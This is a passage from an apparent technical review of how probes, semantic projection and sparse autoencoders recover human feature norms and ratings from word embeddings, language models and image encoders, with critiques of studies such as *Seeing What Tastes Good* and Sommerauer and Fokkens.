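Another baseline keeps the real labels but replaces the trained network with one of the same design with random weights. It measures how much of the score comes from the input. *Seeing What Tastes Good* applies this baseline to SigLIP, an image encoder trained to match pictures with captions. The untrained version reached an average F1 selectivity of 15.4 points, compared with 50.1 after training. Photographs of limes are mostly green, and some of that similarity in color probably survives random processing. A selectivity above zero therefore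 does not show that an image encoder has learned anything about a feature.

The baseline matters for language as well. Hewitt and Liang replaced the two contextual layers of ELMo, an early language model, with an untrained network but kept its trained word vectors, which ELMo computes from spelling. A linear probe on this version reached 96.3% accuracy on part-of-speech tags, close to the 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. But the probe on the second layer was much more selective (31.4 points against 20.6), which suggests that it relied less on recognising individual words.

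An untrained language model could get a similar advantage on feature norms from names that share a word piece, such as *blackbird* and *bluebird*. Random vectors used in place of static word embeddings should score no better than chance, since they encode nothing about spelling or meaning.

### Linear or non-linear probes

A linear probe can miss a feature that the network encodes in a more complicated way. *Seeing What Tastes Good* acknowledges this and notes that Sommerauer and Fokkens got better results with small non-linear probes than with logistic regression. It still uses linear probes because its features have too few positive examples to train anything larger without severe overfitting. For a vector of 300 numbers, a linear probe has to learn 301 values, while a probe with one hidden layer of 100 units has to learn about 30,000.

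*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) trains both linear and non-linear probes on every layer of a model and compares them to infer whether the layer encodes a property linearly. For norms, this comparison makes sense mainly for features with many positive examples. The non-linear probe should also have a small hidden layer and beat the linear one on held-out concepts, since its extra capacity alone could improve its training scores.

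Some non-linear systems predict all the features at once. *semantic-features* (2025), a software tool for studying words in context, averages a word's vectors over the sentences it appears in and trains a network with hidden layers to predict the word's whole row in the norms. What the network learns about common features can improve its predictions of rare ones. Joint prediction helps estimate the features of a new word, but it makes a successful prediction harder to interpret. For example, the network may predict "has claws" well because claws often occur with fur and tails.

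### Predicting production frequency

A yes-or-no label treats a feature that 5 people listed the same as one that 25 people listed. The graded alternative is to predict the production frequency itself with a regression. Ridge regression, which uses the same L2 penalty as above, gives the best weights in a single calculation:

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

X has one row per training concept, y contains the production frequencies, and I is the identity matrix, so adding λI to XᵀX adds λ to each diagonal entry.

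Rubinstein and colleagues used a different linear method, a support vector machine, for both versions of the task. They scaled production frequencies from 0 to 1 and measured the correlation between predicted and actual values on held-out concepts. They also tried nearest neighbours, decision trees and ordinary least squares, all of which did worse.

The graded version adds limited information to the yes-or-no version. If a feature has 25 positives, the other 516 concepts all have a value of zero, and the McRae cut-off removes values of one to four participants. Much of the correlation can therefore come from separating listed from unlisted concepts, which the yes-or-no probe already does. To see whether the probe predicts the grades themselves, researchers can compute the correlation for the positive concepts alone, although 25 values give only a rough estimate.

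For ratings, *Seeing What Tastes Good* fits regressions to the 155 Binder concepts that are also in THINGS and reports the typical size of the error in rating points. Each regression trains on about 124 concepts, and each concept's vector has at least 300 numbers, so the regression can reproduce every training rating exactly. Here too, only the error on held-out concepts is informative.

### Semantic projection

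It is also possible to read some features from word vectors without training a classifier. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic Projection*, build a scale from words with opposite meanings. For size, they subtract the vectors for "small", "little" and "tiny" from those for "large", "big" and "huge" in all nine combinations and average the differences. This is the same as subtracting one group's average from the other's:

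size score of *horse* = x_horse · (average of the "large" words − average of the "small" words)

The dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. A higher score places the horse nearer the "large" end.

Grand and colleagues compared such scores with human ratings for 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals by size or sports by danger. The median correlation was 0.47, and individual correlations ranged from 0.94 for first names by gender to −0.15 for cities by cost. For comparison, the median correlation between one rater and the average of the others was 0.76. When the scores used only the "more" end of the scale, such as "large", their median correlation with human ratings fell to 0.18, and with only the "less" end it fell to zero.

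Projection needs no training labels, so features missing from the norms can't distort the scale, but they would still affect the score if a researcher tested the scale against those norms. Each comparison stays within one category, so the method can't succeed just by distinguishing animals from tools.

The result depends on which opposites the researcher picks. The nine lines for a feature point in different directions, with an average angle of 57 degrees between each line and the average of the other eight. Many listed features, such as "has wheels", have no natural opposite, so testing them still requires a trained probe.

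## What probes have recovered from embeddings, language models and image encoders

Probing with feature norms began with static word embeddings. According to *Seeing What Tastes Good*, Baroni and Lenci (2008) were the first to compare word vectors with the McRae norms. They treated the ten words closest to a concept as its features, without training a classifier. A word can be close to *canary* without naming anything true of canaries, so this method gives little information about any particular feature. In 2015, Rubinstein and colleagues instead trained a separate linear classifier for each of 20 features.

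### Categories, colours and sizes

Of the 20 features, 7 were taxonomic, such as "is a bird", and 13 were attributive, mostly colours and sizes. Rubinstein and colleagues tested them on four embeddings: word2vec, GloVe, dependency word2vec and Distributional Memory. Dependency word2vec is trained on grammatical links, such as the link between a verb and its object, instead of on nearby words. Distributional Memory also uses grammar, along with recurring phrase patterns, and has about 5,000 numbers per word, compared with 300 for the other three.

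| Embedding | Training text | F1, taxonomic | F1, attributive | Correlation, taxonomic | Correlation, attributive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 100 billion tokens | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| GloVe | 840 billion tokens | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Distributional Memory | 3 billion tokens | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Dependency word2vec | Wikipedia | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.28 |

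The correlations come from the version of the task in which the probe predicts production frequency. Both versions show the same gap between taxonomic and attributive features, and the two groups' F1 scores don't overlap. The lowest taxonomic score in any embedding was 0.60, for "is a fruit", and the highest attributive score was 0.50, for "is dangerous". Colours were among the hardest features, with "is white" scoring between 0.11 and 0.22.

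The attributive features had more positive examples than the taxonomic ones (61 on average, against 42), so rarity doesn't explain their lower scores. Random guessing at these base rates would give an F1 of about 0.11 for an attributive feature and 0.08 for a taxonomic one, so correcting for chance makes the gap slightly wider. More training text doesn't seem to close the gap either. GloVe, trained on 840 billion tokens, did worse on attributive features than dependency word2vec, which was trained only on Wikipedia.

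Rubinstein and colleagues suggest that taxonomic features are easier for probes to recover because they occur together with many other features. Animals usually have legs and mouths and make sounds, so text can indicate "is an animal" in many ways. White things have little in common except their colour, so a probe has little else to use if text signals the colour only weakly. To check this, the researchers correlated each feature's column in the McRae table with the other columns and kept the five strongest correlations, which averaged 0.62 for taxonomic features and 0.32 for attributive ones.

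This supports the explanation, although it compares only two averages. A stricter test would measure whether the attributive features with the most strongly correlated neighbours also get the best scores. The comparison also excluded features such as "has feathers", which a probe would probably have predicted about as well as "is a bird". The result therefore applies mainly to features that cut across categories, and many attributive features in the norms do not.

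Features missing from the norms may explain part of the gap. People are more likely to mention that a swan is white than that a house can be white, so many zeros in the colour columns are probably wrong. But these errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because taxonomic features are still among the easiest to predict in *Seeing What Tastes Good*, where GPT-4o had filled in the missing labels.

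Some features that cut across categories are also easier to recover than others. "Is dangerous" was the best recovered attributive feature in all four embeddings, and Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018) later found that embeddings encode it reliably, according to *Seeing What Tastes Good*. Texts about dangerous things of any category often describe harm, whereas writers have few reasons to mention that a plate is white.

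### Perceptual features in 775 probes

Lucy and Gauthier tested far more features, so they could compare whole feature types. Their pilot work on the McRae norms suggested that embeddings predict perceptual features, such as how things look, sound or feel, less well than functional and taxonomic ones. They tested this on the 775 CSLB features with at least five positives. The last column below gives the 95% confidence interval for how far the median F1 of functional and taxonomic features exceeded that of perceptual features.

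| Embedding | Training text | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, Common Crawl | 840 billion tokens | 7.7 to 24.0 |
| word2vec, Google News | 100 billion tokens | 7.1 to 20.6 |
| GloVe, Wikipedia and Gigaword | 6 billion tokens | −1.3 to 15.7 |

The hypothesis held for two of the three embeddings. In the third, functional features (what things do and what people do with them) scored far lower on average than perceptual ones. That embedding was trained on less than 1% as much text as the other GloVe vectors, so functional features may take more text to learn. But the two GloVe sets were also trained on different kinds of text, and one comparison can't separate the effect of the kind of text from the effect of the amount.

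Every feature type had both high and low scores. "Has whiskers" and "has a shell" scored above 50%, while "is triangular" and "is curved" scored below it. Many of the visual features that scored well name a part, such as legs or an engine, and parts tend to be more closely associated with a category than shapes are. Encyclopaedic features had the lowest median in all three embeddings. If Lucy and Gauthier had counted them as non-perceptual instead of leaving them out of the comparison, the gap between perceptual and non-perceptual features would have been smaller.

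A more serious problem is that Lucy and Gauthier never say they computed F1 on held-out concepts, and their scores are high enough to suggest that they used the training concepts. The typical median score was 78% for a group of twelve weapons and 76% for seventeen flowers and other plants, even though many of the features were rare. Rubinstein and colleagues tested only common features, yet their held-out averages for attributive features never rose above 37%.

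Even if the scores do come from the training concepts, a low score probably still indicates a feature that the vectors predict badly. Many of the scores would be perfect without the penalty, and leave-one-out testing selects a strong penalty when a weaker one does badly on the left-out concepts. The comparison between feature types may therefore still hold, but the percentages are not comparable with those from other studies.

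Scores from word2vec and the larger GloVe set had a correlation of 0.83 across features, although the two embeddings use different algorithms and different text. Lucy and Gauthier suggest that learning from word co-occurrence may miss certain kinds of information whatever the algorithm, or that some features may have bad labels, which would lower the score for any embedding. They could not separate these explanations with the norms they had, and note that missing features may have led them to underestimate the embeddings in every feature type.

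They also grouped the concepts into 40 domains and found that scores within a domain were very similar. Foods such as bread, cheese and jam had a typical score of 61%, compared with 82% for books, menus and other things to read. Some of this similarity comes from the clustering formula, which placed concepts with similar scores closer together. Still, the differences between domains show that a study's average depends on which concepts its norms include.

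### Photographs, and words in context

Photographs might supply information about colour and shape that text may lack. Collell and Moens (2016) compared text and images in *Is an image worth more than a thousand words?*. Lucy and Gauthier cite the study as showing that word vectors fail to predict many visual features and that vectors from image models improve the predictions. *Seeing What Tastes Good* cites it for finding only slight differences between the two sources across feature types. The two accounts are compatible if images help with visual features in general but the advantage is small or uneven. Other researchers combined the two kinds of vector, and some predicted norms better with the combination than with either kind alone.

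The other improvement was to replace static embeddings with contextual representations. *Seeing What Tastes Good* cites two studies as evidence that contextual models do better on this task. Forbes, Holtzman and Choi (2019) asked whether language models learn physical common sense, and Bhatia and Richie (2024) used transformer networks (the design behind BERT and later language models) to model human conceptual knowledge.

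Its own results show that this doesn't hold for every model and recipe. BERT's average F1 selectivity was 33.8 points at best and GPT-2's was 31.0, compared with 39.1 for GloVe. The researchers tried only two recipes for BERT. For GPT-2 they tried only one, which averaged all the word's tokens at the last layer. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so using only the last token would probably have raised its score, as it did for Gemma. A low score for a contextual model may therefore reflect how the researchers extracted the vectors, a choice that GloVe doesn't require.

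### Comparing sixteen trained networks on the same features

*Seeing What Tastes Good* is the broadest comparison so far. It trained probes for the 278 features of McRae×THINGS on sixteen trained networks and one untrained one. Image encoders received photographs, and language models received words or sentences. The Binder column gives the typical error in points on a seven-level scale, so lower is better.

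| Network | Input | What it learned from | F1 selectivity | Binder error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | photographs | images with captions | 50.1 | 0.71 |
| PaliGemma | photographs | SigLIP, then more images with text | 49.9 | 0.73 |
| Gemma (2 billion parameters) | sentences | text | 49.8 | 0.67 |
| CLIP, image encoder | photographs | images with captions | 48.4 | 0.74 |
| Swin-V2 | photographs | images | 47.0 | 0.74 |
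| Qwen2.5-VL | photographs | images with text | 46.8 | 0.79 |
| DeBERTa | sentences | text | 45.5 | 0.68 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | photographs | CLIP, then images with text | 45.0 | 0.83 |
| DINOv2 | photographs | images | 44.5 | 0.80 |
| Numberbatch | words | text and a knowledge graph | 44.1 | 0.83 |
| Max ViT, larger set | photographs | 14 million labelled images | 43.3 | 0.84 |
| CLIP, text encoder | words | images with captions | 43.0 | 0.81 |
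| FastText | words | text | 40.2 | 0.91 |
| GloVe | words | text | 39.1 | 0.89 |
| ViT-MAE | photographs | images | 35.6 | 0.94 |
| Max ViT, smaller set | photographs | 1.3 million labelled images | 29.0 | 1.37 |
| SigLIP, untrained | photographs | nothing | 15.4 | 1.43 |

The top three differ by only 0.3 points, far less than the effect of changing the recipe for Gemma. Gemma's probes found 57% of the positive concepts on average, and 69% of their "yes" answers were correct. For GloVe's probes, the figures were 51% and 52%. Even the best networks' probes therefore miss many labels, and some of those labels are GPT-4o's mistakes.

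The most surprising scores came from image encoders trained without captions. Swin-V2 reached 47.0, well above GloVe and only about three points below Gemma. *Seeing What Tastes Good* describes it as self-supervised, meaning that it learned by reconstructing hidden parts of images without category labels. However, its images came from ImageNet-21K, which includes labels, and the name of the released model doesn't show whether training used them. DINOv2, which scored 44.5, is a clearer example of learning without labels. It was trained on 142 million unlabeled images.

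The researchers suggest that training on category labels may even be harmful, because Max ViT, which was trained to name the object in each photograph, did worse than Swin-V2. The comparison is weak because the two networks also have different designs. The number of images and labels clearly matters too, as Max ViT improved from 29.0 to 43.3 when trained on the larger set. The suggestion also conflicts with earlier work cited in the paper, in which Li and colleagues (2024) found that image encoders trained on category labels matched language models better than self-supervised ones did.

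Captions seem to help, since the best image encoders all learned from them. But SigLIP and CLIP also had far more training images than the encoders without captions, so the table can't show how much of their lead is due to language. Adding more language later brought no clear benefit. PaliGemma's encoder, which started as SigLIP's, scored 0.2 points lower than SigLIP, and LLaVA-1.5, which builds on CLIP's image encoder, scored 3.4 points lower than CLIP.

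### Which features are easiest

Taxonomic features, visible movements and tastes were the easiest of the ten feature types to recover. The result for tastes doesn't show that image encoders represent flavour, because the taste type contains only "tastes good" and "tastes sweet", whose positive examples are all foods, and an encoder can recognise food without any information about flavour. Many of the movement features, such as "eats grass", similarly apply only to animals.

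Image encoders generally did better than language models on colours. On functional and encyclopaedic features, where language models might be expected to do better, image encoders, especially those that learned from captions, still did better than static word embeddings and, to some extent, better than Gemma and DeBERTa. Things with the same use often look alike, which may be enough for a probe to predict their function.

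Individual features show differences that the averages for each type hide. These are the F1 selectivity scores for four features:

| Feature | Swin-V2 | Gemma | CLIP, image encoder | CLIP, text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has 4 legs | 78.5 | 75.7 | 76.6 | 71.6 |
| tastes sweet | 72.9 | 71.8 | 72.9 | 59.8 |
| made of wood | 46.1 | 49.7 | 47.8 | 43.8 |
| is dangerous | 38.7 | 51.0 | 44.8 | 38.9 |

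Gemma leads Swin-V2 by 12 points on danger, which a photograph may not show, but it is also slightly ahead on wood, which a photograph usually shows. The probes' mistakes are better evidence of what they rely on. Those for Swin-V2 and CLIP's image encoder predicted that a tablecloth has four legs, probably because photographs of tablecloths also contain tables. All four probes predicted that a kangaroo has four legs and that a ski isn't made of wood. Other apparent mistakes are arguable, because GPT-4o labelled corkscrews as not dangerous and tomato sauce as not sweet, and some people would disagree with those labels.

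"Is a mammal" was the easiest feature for the networks in general, and the hardest was "different sizes", which McRae participants listed for things that come in several sizes. "Different sizes" describes variation within a category, and averaging the vectors of a concept's photographs removes most of that variation before probing. A probe could therefore fail on this feature even if the image encoder represents the size of each object well.

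Features that were easy for one network were mostly easy for the others. Scores across features correlated highly between networks, and somewhat more highly between two image encoders or two language models than between one of each. The researchers take this as a sign that good networks converge on similar representations, whatever they learn from. The second explanation that Lucy and Gauthier considered applies here too. A feature with clean labels that closely follow a category is easier for any network, so the scores could correlate even if the networks represented the concepts quite differently.

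To measure the influence of categories, the researchers used the broad groups in the THINGS database, such as animals and food. For each feature, they calculated the largest share of its positive concepts that belonged to any one group, then correlated these shares with the probe scores. The correlation was 0.59 for CLIP's image encoder, 0.58 for FastText, 0.55 for Swin-V2 and 0.54 for Gemma. In most trained networks, how closely a feature follows a category therefore accounts for about 30% of the variation in probe scores between features. Even the untrained network had a correlation of 0.34. The three highest correlations came from one image encoder and two word embeddings with quite different probe scores, so the dependence on categories is not limited to text models or weak networks.

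### Binder and Lancaster ratings

On the Binder ratings, Gemma moves from third to first and DeBERTa from seventh to second, while the best image encoders fall slightly behind. The static word embeddings GloVe and FastText stay near the bottom. This may be because models of sentences capture more of what people feel, do and experience with an object, which the Binder dimensions cover and most McRae features don't.

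The difference depends partly on the scoring. When the probes were trained to predict only whether a concept was above or below the median on each dimension, F1 selectivity was 25.7 for Gemma, 25.5 for CLIP's image encoder and 23.3 for GloVe. The regressions had only about 124 training concepts and no regularisation penalty. Such regressions tend to generalise worst when the vector length is not much greater than the number of training examples. This may have hurt the static embeddings, which have 300 numbers per vector, more than Gemma, which has 2,048.

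Measuring error in rating points can also make a dimension look easier to predict than it is. "Angry" had the lowest error of all the Binder dimensions, and the study describes negative emotions as relatively easy. But the 155 concepts are concrete objects, and most of them presumably have little to do with anger. If nearly every rating is low, a regression that always predicted the average would also have a small error. Dimensions related to sound had the largest errors, perhaps because the objects differ more in how much noise they make.

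The same problem affects one conclusion in *Words that make SENSE* (Gupta, Mintz and Thomason, 2026). The paper predicts the eleven Lancaster dimensions for 34,110 words and phrases from word2vec, GloVe and BERT. It concludes that text captures taste and smell well because the errors were lowest for those senses. But most words have nothing to do with taste or smell, so guessing the average rating for every word already gives a low error. A probe's improvement over that guess is more informative.

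Across all eleven dimensions, predicting the average rating gave a squared error of 0.028 on ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The probes reduced this error by 29% to 46%, to between 0.015 and 0.020. The best result, 0.015, came from using word2vec and averaging the ratings of the five closest words in the training set. A small neural network reached 0.016. The ratings can therefore be predictable just because similar words have similar ratings, even if no part of the vector represents taste.

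### Where in a language model ratings can be read

With contextual models, researchers can also ask which layers contain the information. Tikhomirova and Wulff answer this for ratings and other word measures, but not for listed features. They test five encoders, which read text in both directions and have up to 570 million parameters, and five decoders, which read from left to right and have 14 to 32 billion. Their 58 measures are available for an overlapping set of 9,966 words, about half of them nouns.

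To summarise where in a model a measure is easiest to read, they calculate a centre of mass:

centre of mass = Σ (ℓ / L) × gain at layer ℓ / Σ gain at layer ℓ

Here ℓ is the layer number, L is the number of layers, and the gain is the layer's selectivity minus the lowest selectivity of any layer. If a model's four layers have gains of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, the centre of mass is (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1) / 0.5 = 0.75, three quarters of the way through the model.

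Measures of how often people use a word had the earliest centres of mass, while those of concreteness, emotional tone and other measures of experience came later. The order was similar across models, with a rank correlation above 0.30 between any two models' centres and above 0.70 for some pairs of the same type. It remained when the researchers removed word frequency and the other measures that come from text rather than from people. A plausible reason is that a model can recognise a common word from the token itself, while the word's emotional tone depends more on the surrounding sentence.

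When Tikhomirova and Wulff supplied context, selectivity stayed at 80% to 90% of its peak through large parts of the network, so the order doesn't mean that each kind of information sits in its own layer. The centre of mass doesn't show this, because it reduces both a broad plateau and a sharp peak to a single position. Without context, the peaks were sharper and came later, so a study of isolated words would have reached different conclusions about where the same model represents this information.

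The models also differed in ways that their type doesn't explain. In RoBERTa, an encoder, the information was spread across many layers, whereas in Qwen3-32B, a decoder, it peaked sharply in the middle layers. Late layers were a poor choice in both types. In the decoders, the best layer was in the last fifth for fewer than 1% of the combinations of model and measure.

There is much less evidence about layers for listed features. *Seeing What Tastes Good* reports 36.5 points for Gemma's first layer and 44.9 for its last, using the same sentences and token averaging for both. Listed features therefore become easier to read somewhere after the first layer, but the two scores don't show where, or whether "is a bird" peaks at a different depth from "is yellow". Finding out would require probing every layer for each feature, and the ratings give no reason to assume that all features follow the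 same profile across layers.

### Larger language models

The largest language model in the listed-feature studies above is Gemma, with 2 billion parameters. No study on arXiv seems to train probes for listed features on a larger language model, so it is unknown whether the tie between Gemma and the best image encoders would hold for current models.

Work on ratings has used larger models. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) studied Llama models with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. They used a form of semantic projection to place 360 words on each of 32 scales, such as soft to hard, with ten pairs of opposites for each scale. An average of 24 people had rated each word on each scale.

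The correlations with these ratings ranged from just above 0.3 to above 0.8, depending on the scale. The larger model did slightly worse than the smaller one. Kozlowski and Boutyline compared one layer from each model, chosen after preliminary tests, 30% of the way through the small model and 50% through the large one. Another layer might have changed the order, but this comparison provides no evidence that the ratings are easier to read from a model more than twenty times as large.

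The 32 scales overlap considerably. If they were unrelated, the three directions that explain the most variation would account for about 9% of it, but they accounted for more than 45% in the small model and more than 33% in the large one. People's ratings overlap in a similar way, since people tend to call the same things beautiful and good. A high correlation on a scale such as beautiful to ugly may therefore come partly from a general difference between good and bad.

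This overlap also affected the models' answers. Kozlowski and Boutyline pushed a word's vector along one scale and then asked the model to choose between opposites from another, such as "soft" and "hard". The more similar the two directions were, the more the answer shifted. This shift was smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, but so was the shift on the targeted scale.

### Sparse autoencoders

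A linear probe tests for a feature that the researcher has already named, but a sparse autoencoder is trained without named features. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's vectors from a large set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers then inspect these units, which they usually also call features, to find out what activates them. Matching the units to a norm set would show whether a feature such as "has wheels" has its own unit. No study on arXiv appears to have done this with listed features.

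The closest work matches units to ratings. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) examined Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters. They collected 426 nouns from four sets of ratings and sorted them into four groups: sensory and motor, internal states, social, and abstract. They had a language model write ten sentences ending in each noun, removed the noun, and recorded which units were active just before it would have appeared. A unit became a candidate for a group if it was typically active for at least five of that group's nouns.

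They then measured each candidate unit's activity while the model prepared to list the properties of a word, and compared it with human ratings of 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, such as colour, emotion and morality. For most dimensions, the best unit's activity had a correlation between 0.6 and 0.8 with the ratings, but the correlations were weaker for space, quantity and time. For some dimensions, a single unit's activity matched the human ratings more closely than the model's own ratings did when it was asked for them.

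Choosing the best of many units inflates such correlations, but probably not by enough to explain these. With 751 unrelated values, the best of 10,000 random units would typically reach a correlation of only about 0.15. A bigger concern is that the dimensions overlap. Concrete nouns tend to score high on colour, touch and visible form, so a unit that responds to concrete nouns in general could match all three dimensions well. Chlapanis and colleagues report that some of their units also respond to words outside the dimension they matched.

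They then tested the matches by holding a unit at a high level of activity while the smaller model listed properties of abstract nouns. The social unit raised the share of social properties by 14.7%, and the internal unit raised the share of properties about emotions and internal states by 9.4%. The sensory and motor units had smaller effects, of about 5% each. These results show that the units influence what the model writes, which a successful linear probe can't show. But the units correspond to broad categories of properties, which are much less specific than features such as "is yellow" or "has wheels". Failing to find a unit for one of those features would be weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it, because a sparse autoencoder captures only part of what a model's vectors contain.

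## Checking whether a probe has found the feature or only the category

A probe learns a feature from the concepts that have it, so it can equally well use any other trait that those concepts share. Take an invented set of 1,000 concepts, of which 200 are foods. "Tastes sweet" is true of 60 concepts, and 57 of them are foods. A probe that detects only food answers "yes" to all 200 foods, which gives 57 hits, 143 false alarms and 3 misses:

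F1 = 2 × 57 / (2 × 57 + 143 + 3) = 0.44

Random guessing at the base rate would score about 0.06, so the food detector does far better than chance without any information about sweetness. A probe for a narrower category can score even higher. If 70 of the foods are fruits and desserts, and 50 of those are sweet, a probe that detects fruits and desserts has an F1 of 0.77, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that the vectors encode sweetness.

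Testing a probe with random labels doesn't show whether it has found the feature or only the category. This problem also occurs with real data. The probes in *Seeing What Tastes Good* scored higher on features that closely follow a category.

### Features that cut across categories

In *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018) looked for features that a single category can't explain. "Is dangerous", for example, is true of weapons, some animals and some drugs. If a probe can distinguish these from similar but harmless things, it has probably found the feature rather than only a category.

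Sommerauer and Fokkens started with CSLB features that had at least 20 positive concepts. The zeros in CSLB were not reliable negatives. For example, participants had called a falcon a bird but not an animal. Sommerauer and Fokkens therefore inferred some labels from other features, since being a bird implies being an animal, and being a food almost certainly rules out having wheels. They then checked the results by hand. This corrected many labels, but the resulting negatives for "has wheels" were mostly foods, animals and plants, so a probe could succeed just by detecting vehicles.

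To get harder examples, they asked crowd workers whether a feature applied to a word, with the options "yes", "mostly", "possibly" and "no". The words were ones that their first classifiers had wrongly accepted, and ones whose vectors were close to those of positive examples or of hand-picked words (*car*, *sledge* and *ship* for "has wheels"). They counted "yes" and "mostly" as positive and "no" as negative, and left out "possibly" and disputed cases.

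They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on word2vec vectors, leaving out one word at a time for testing. For comparison, they used a method that relies only on overall similarity, averaging the vectors of the positive words and labeling the words nearest to that average as positive. They varied the number of nearest words from 100 to 1,000 and reported the best result for each feature. If only the classifiers did well, they took this as a sign that the vectors encode the feature. If neither method did well, the vectors probably lack it.

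The table below shows F1 scores. The scores for always answering "yes" follow from the numbers of positives and negatives, and the others come from Sommerauer and Fokkens. The neural network column gives the better of two runs, and an asterisk marks results based only on crowd-checked words.

| Feature | Positives / negatives | Always "yes" | Nearest words | Logistic regression | Neural network |
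|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| used in cooking | 142 / 61 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| has wheels | 79 / 349 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| found in seas* | 47 / 28 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| is dangerous* | 131 / 84 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| does kill* | 67 / 49 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| made of wood | 87 / 282 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| is black | 42 / 89 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
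| is red | 29 / 80 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| is yellow | 24 / 68 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.64 |

Sommerauer and Fokkens conclude that embeddings tend to represent what things do and how they affect other things, but not how they look. Some of the classifications support this. The classifiers labelled a rhinoceros as dangerous but not a giraffe or a zebra, and they labelled cocaine as dangerous although its vector is far from the average vector of the dangerous things. They also separated unicycles and ambulances from sleds and skidoos, which have no wheels.

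The probes for red and yellow did badly, as the researchers had predicted. The probes for black and wood did better than predicted, but probably because they could rely on an item's category instead of the feature. Many of the negatives for "made of wood" were animals and foods, and many of the positives for "is black" were animals.

Sommerauer and Fokkens also tested classifiers on ambiguous words. They trained the classifiers on words that name only an animal or only a food, then tested them on a set that included words for both, such as *chicken*. They expected the classifiers to find both meanings, but F1 was 0.88 for "is an animal" and only 0.36 for "is food", because the classifiers detected only each word's dominant meaning.

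The nearest-word method is a weak comparison. For "is dangerous", it scored 0.61, which is worse than answering "yes" every time. It also looks for positives around a single average, so it can't cover weapons, animals and drugs at once, whereas a linear probe can learn several categories. A probe could therefore beat this method by learning only a handful of dangerous categories.

The contrast between danger and colour is also less clear than the raw scores suggest, because "is dangerous" has more positives than negatives, while "is yellow" has far fewer positives than negatives. For both features, the neural network closes about 40% of the gap between the score for always answering "yes" and a perfect score. The logistic regression closes about 40% of the gap for danger but only 10% for yellow. These figures are rough, especially for yellow, which has only 24 positives, and they don't justify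 saying that embeddings lack information about colour.

Researchers can use several stricter checks. The following parts describe them roughly from weakest to strongest.

### Comparing with category labels

The simplest check is to train another probe that receives only each concept's category, and see whether the network's vectors do better. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, propose a more careful version of this kind of comparison. Applied to norms, it would give one probe the category labels alone and another the labels together with the vectors:

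gain = score(labels and vectors) − score(labels)

Combining the vectors with the category labels matters because the vectors may lack information that the labels contain. A network might distinguish sweet things from savoury ones but represent the category of food badly. Its vectors alone could then score lower than the labels alone, even though the vectors add information about sweetness.

Hewitt and colleagues tested their method on grammatical labels, names and sentiment, not on feature norms. For parts of speech in the language model ELMo, they used the model's input vectors as the baseline. The usual method, subtracting the baseline's score, gave 0.20 bits of information for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second. Their combined probe gave 0.22 and 0.20, so the second layer had lost less information than subtraction suggested.

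The choice of score can make this check misleading. In the invented example, 28.5% of foods are sweet. A logistic regression that receives only the label "food" gives every food a probability of 0.285, so it predicts "not sweet" each time and has an F1 of 0. Almost any probe on the vectors would then seem to add a lot beyond the category label.

Hewitt and colleagues avoid this by scoring the probe's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers. Before a probe receives any information, the uncertainty about whether a concept is sweet is 0.33 bits. The label "food" alone removes almost 40% of that uncertainty, leaving 0.20 bits. The score for the vectors counts only how much they reduce the remaining 0.20 bits.

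A gain shows that the vectors contain useful information beyond the labels, but that information could be a finer category. For example, a detector of fruits and desserts would still beat the label "food". Researchers can add finer labels, but if they go far enough, each concept has its own category and there is nothing left to test.

### Testing within one category

Another option is to test the probe only on foods. A food detector gives every food the same score, so it can't rank sweet foods above savoury ones. It still gets an F1 of 0.44, because it answers "yes" to all 200 foods. Researchers therefore need to recalculate the baseline within the category or use a ranking measure.

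The zebra and sled examples from Sommerauer and Fokkens are successes of this kind, but they are selected cases. The study doesn't report separate scores for animals or vehicles, so it's unclear how often the classifiers got such distinctions right.

A probe can still score well within a category by detecting subcategories. In the invented example, the detector of fruits and desserts has an F1 of 0.79 when tested on foods alone. Some features can't be tested this way because they hardly vary within a category. Nearly all birds have feathers, so a test on birds alone would have almost no negatives.

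Missing features also distort a within-category test more, because most mammals labeled as lacking "has teeth" would in fact have teeth. Such a test therefore needs labels from feature verification.

### Holding out whole categories

Researchers can instead train a probe on some categories and test it on others. For "is dangerous", they could train it on weapons and animals and test it on drugs and diseases, including harmless examples from each category. A probe that has learned only to detect guns and predators would have no basis for separating heroin from aspirin.

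Sommerauer and Fokkens planned to do this but didn't. They left out only one word at a time, so when they tested the classifiers on cocaine, the training data still included other dangerous drugs, such as methamphetamine and oxycodone. The classifiers could have got cocaine right because of its similarity to those drugs.

Success on a held-out category is good evidence that the probe has found something common to very different concepts, but that may not be the feature itself. A probe for "is dangerous" might instead detect an association with injury and death, which texts about dangerous things often mention. Texts about ambulances and bandages often mention them too, so including words like "ambulance" and "bandage" among the negatives would test for this.

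A failure is harder to interpret because the network may represent the danger of a disease differently from the danger of a knife. A probe trained on knives would then miss information that the vectors contain. The test also requires enough positives in several categories. In the invented example, only three sweet things aren't foods, which is far too few.

### Matching negatives for similarity

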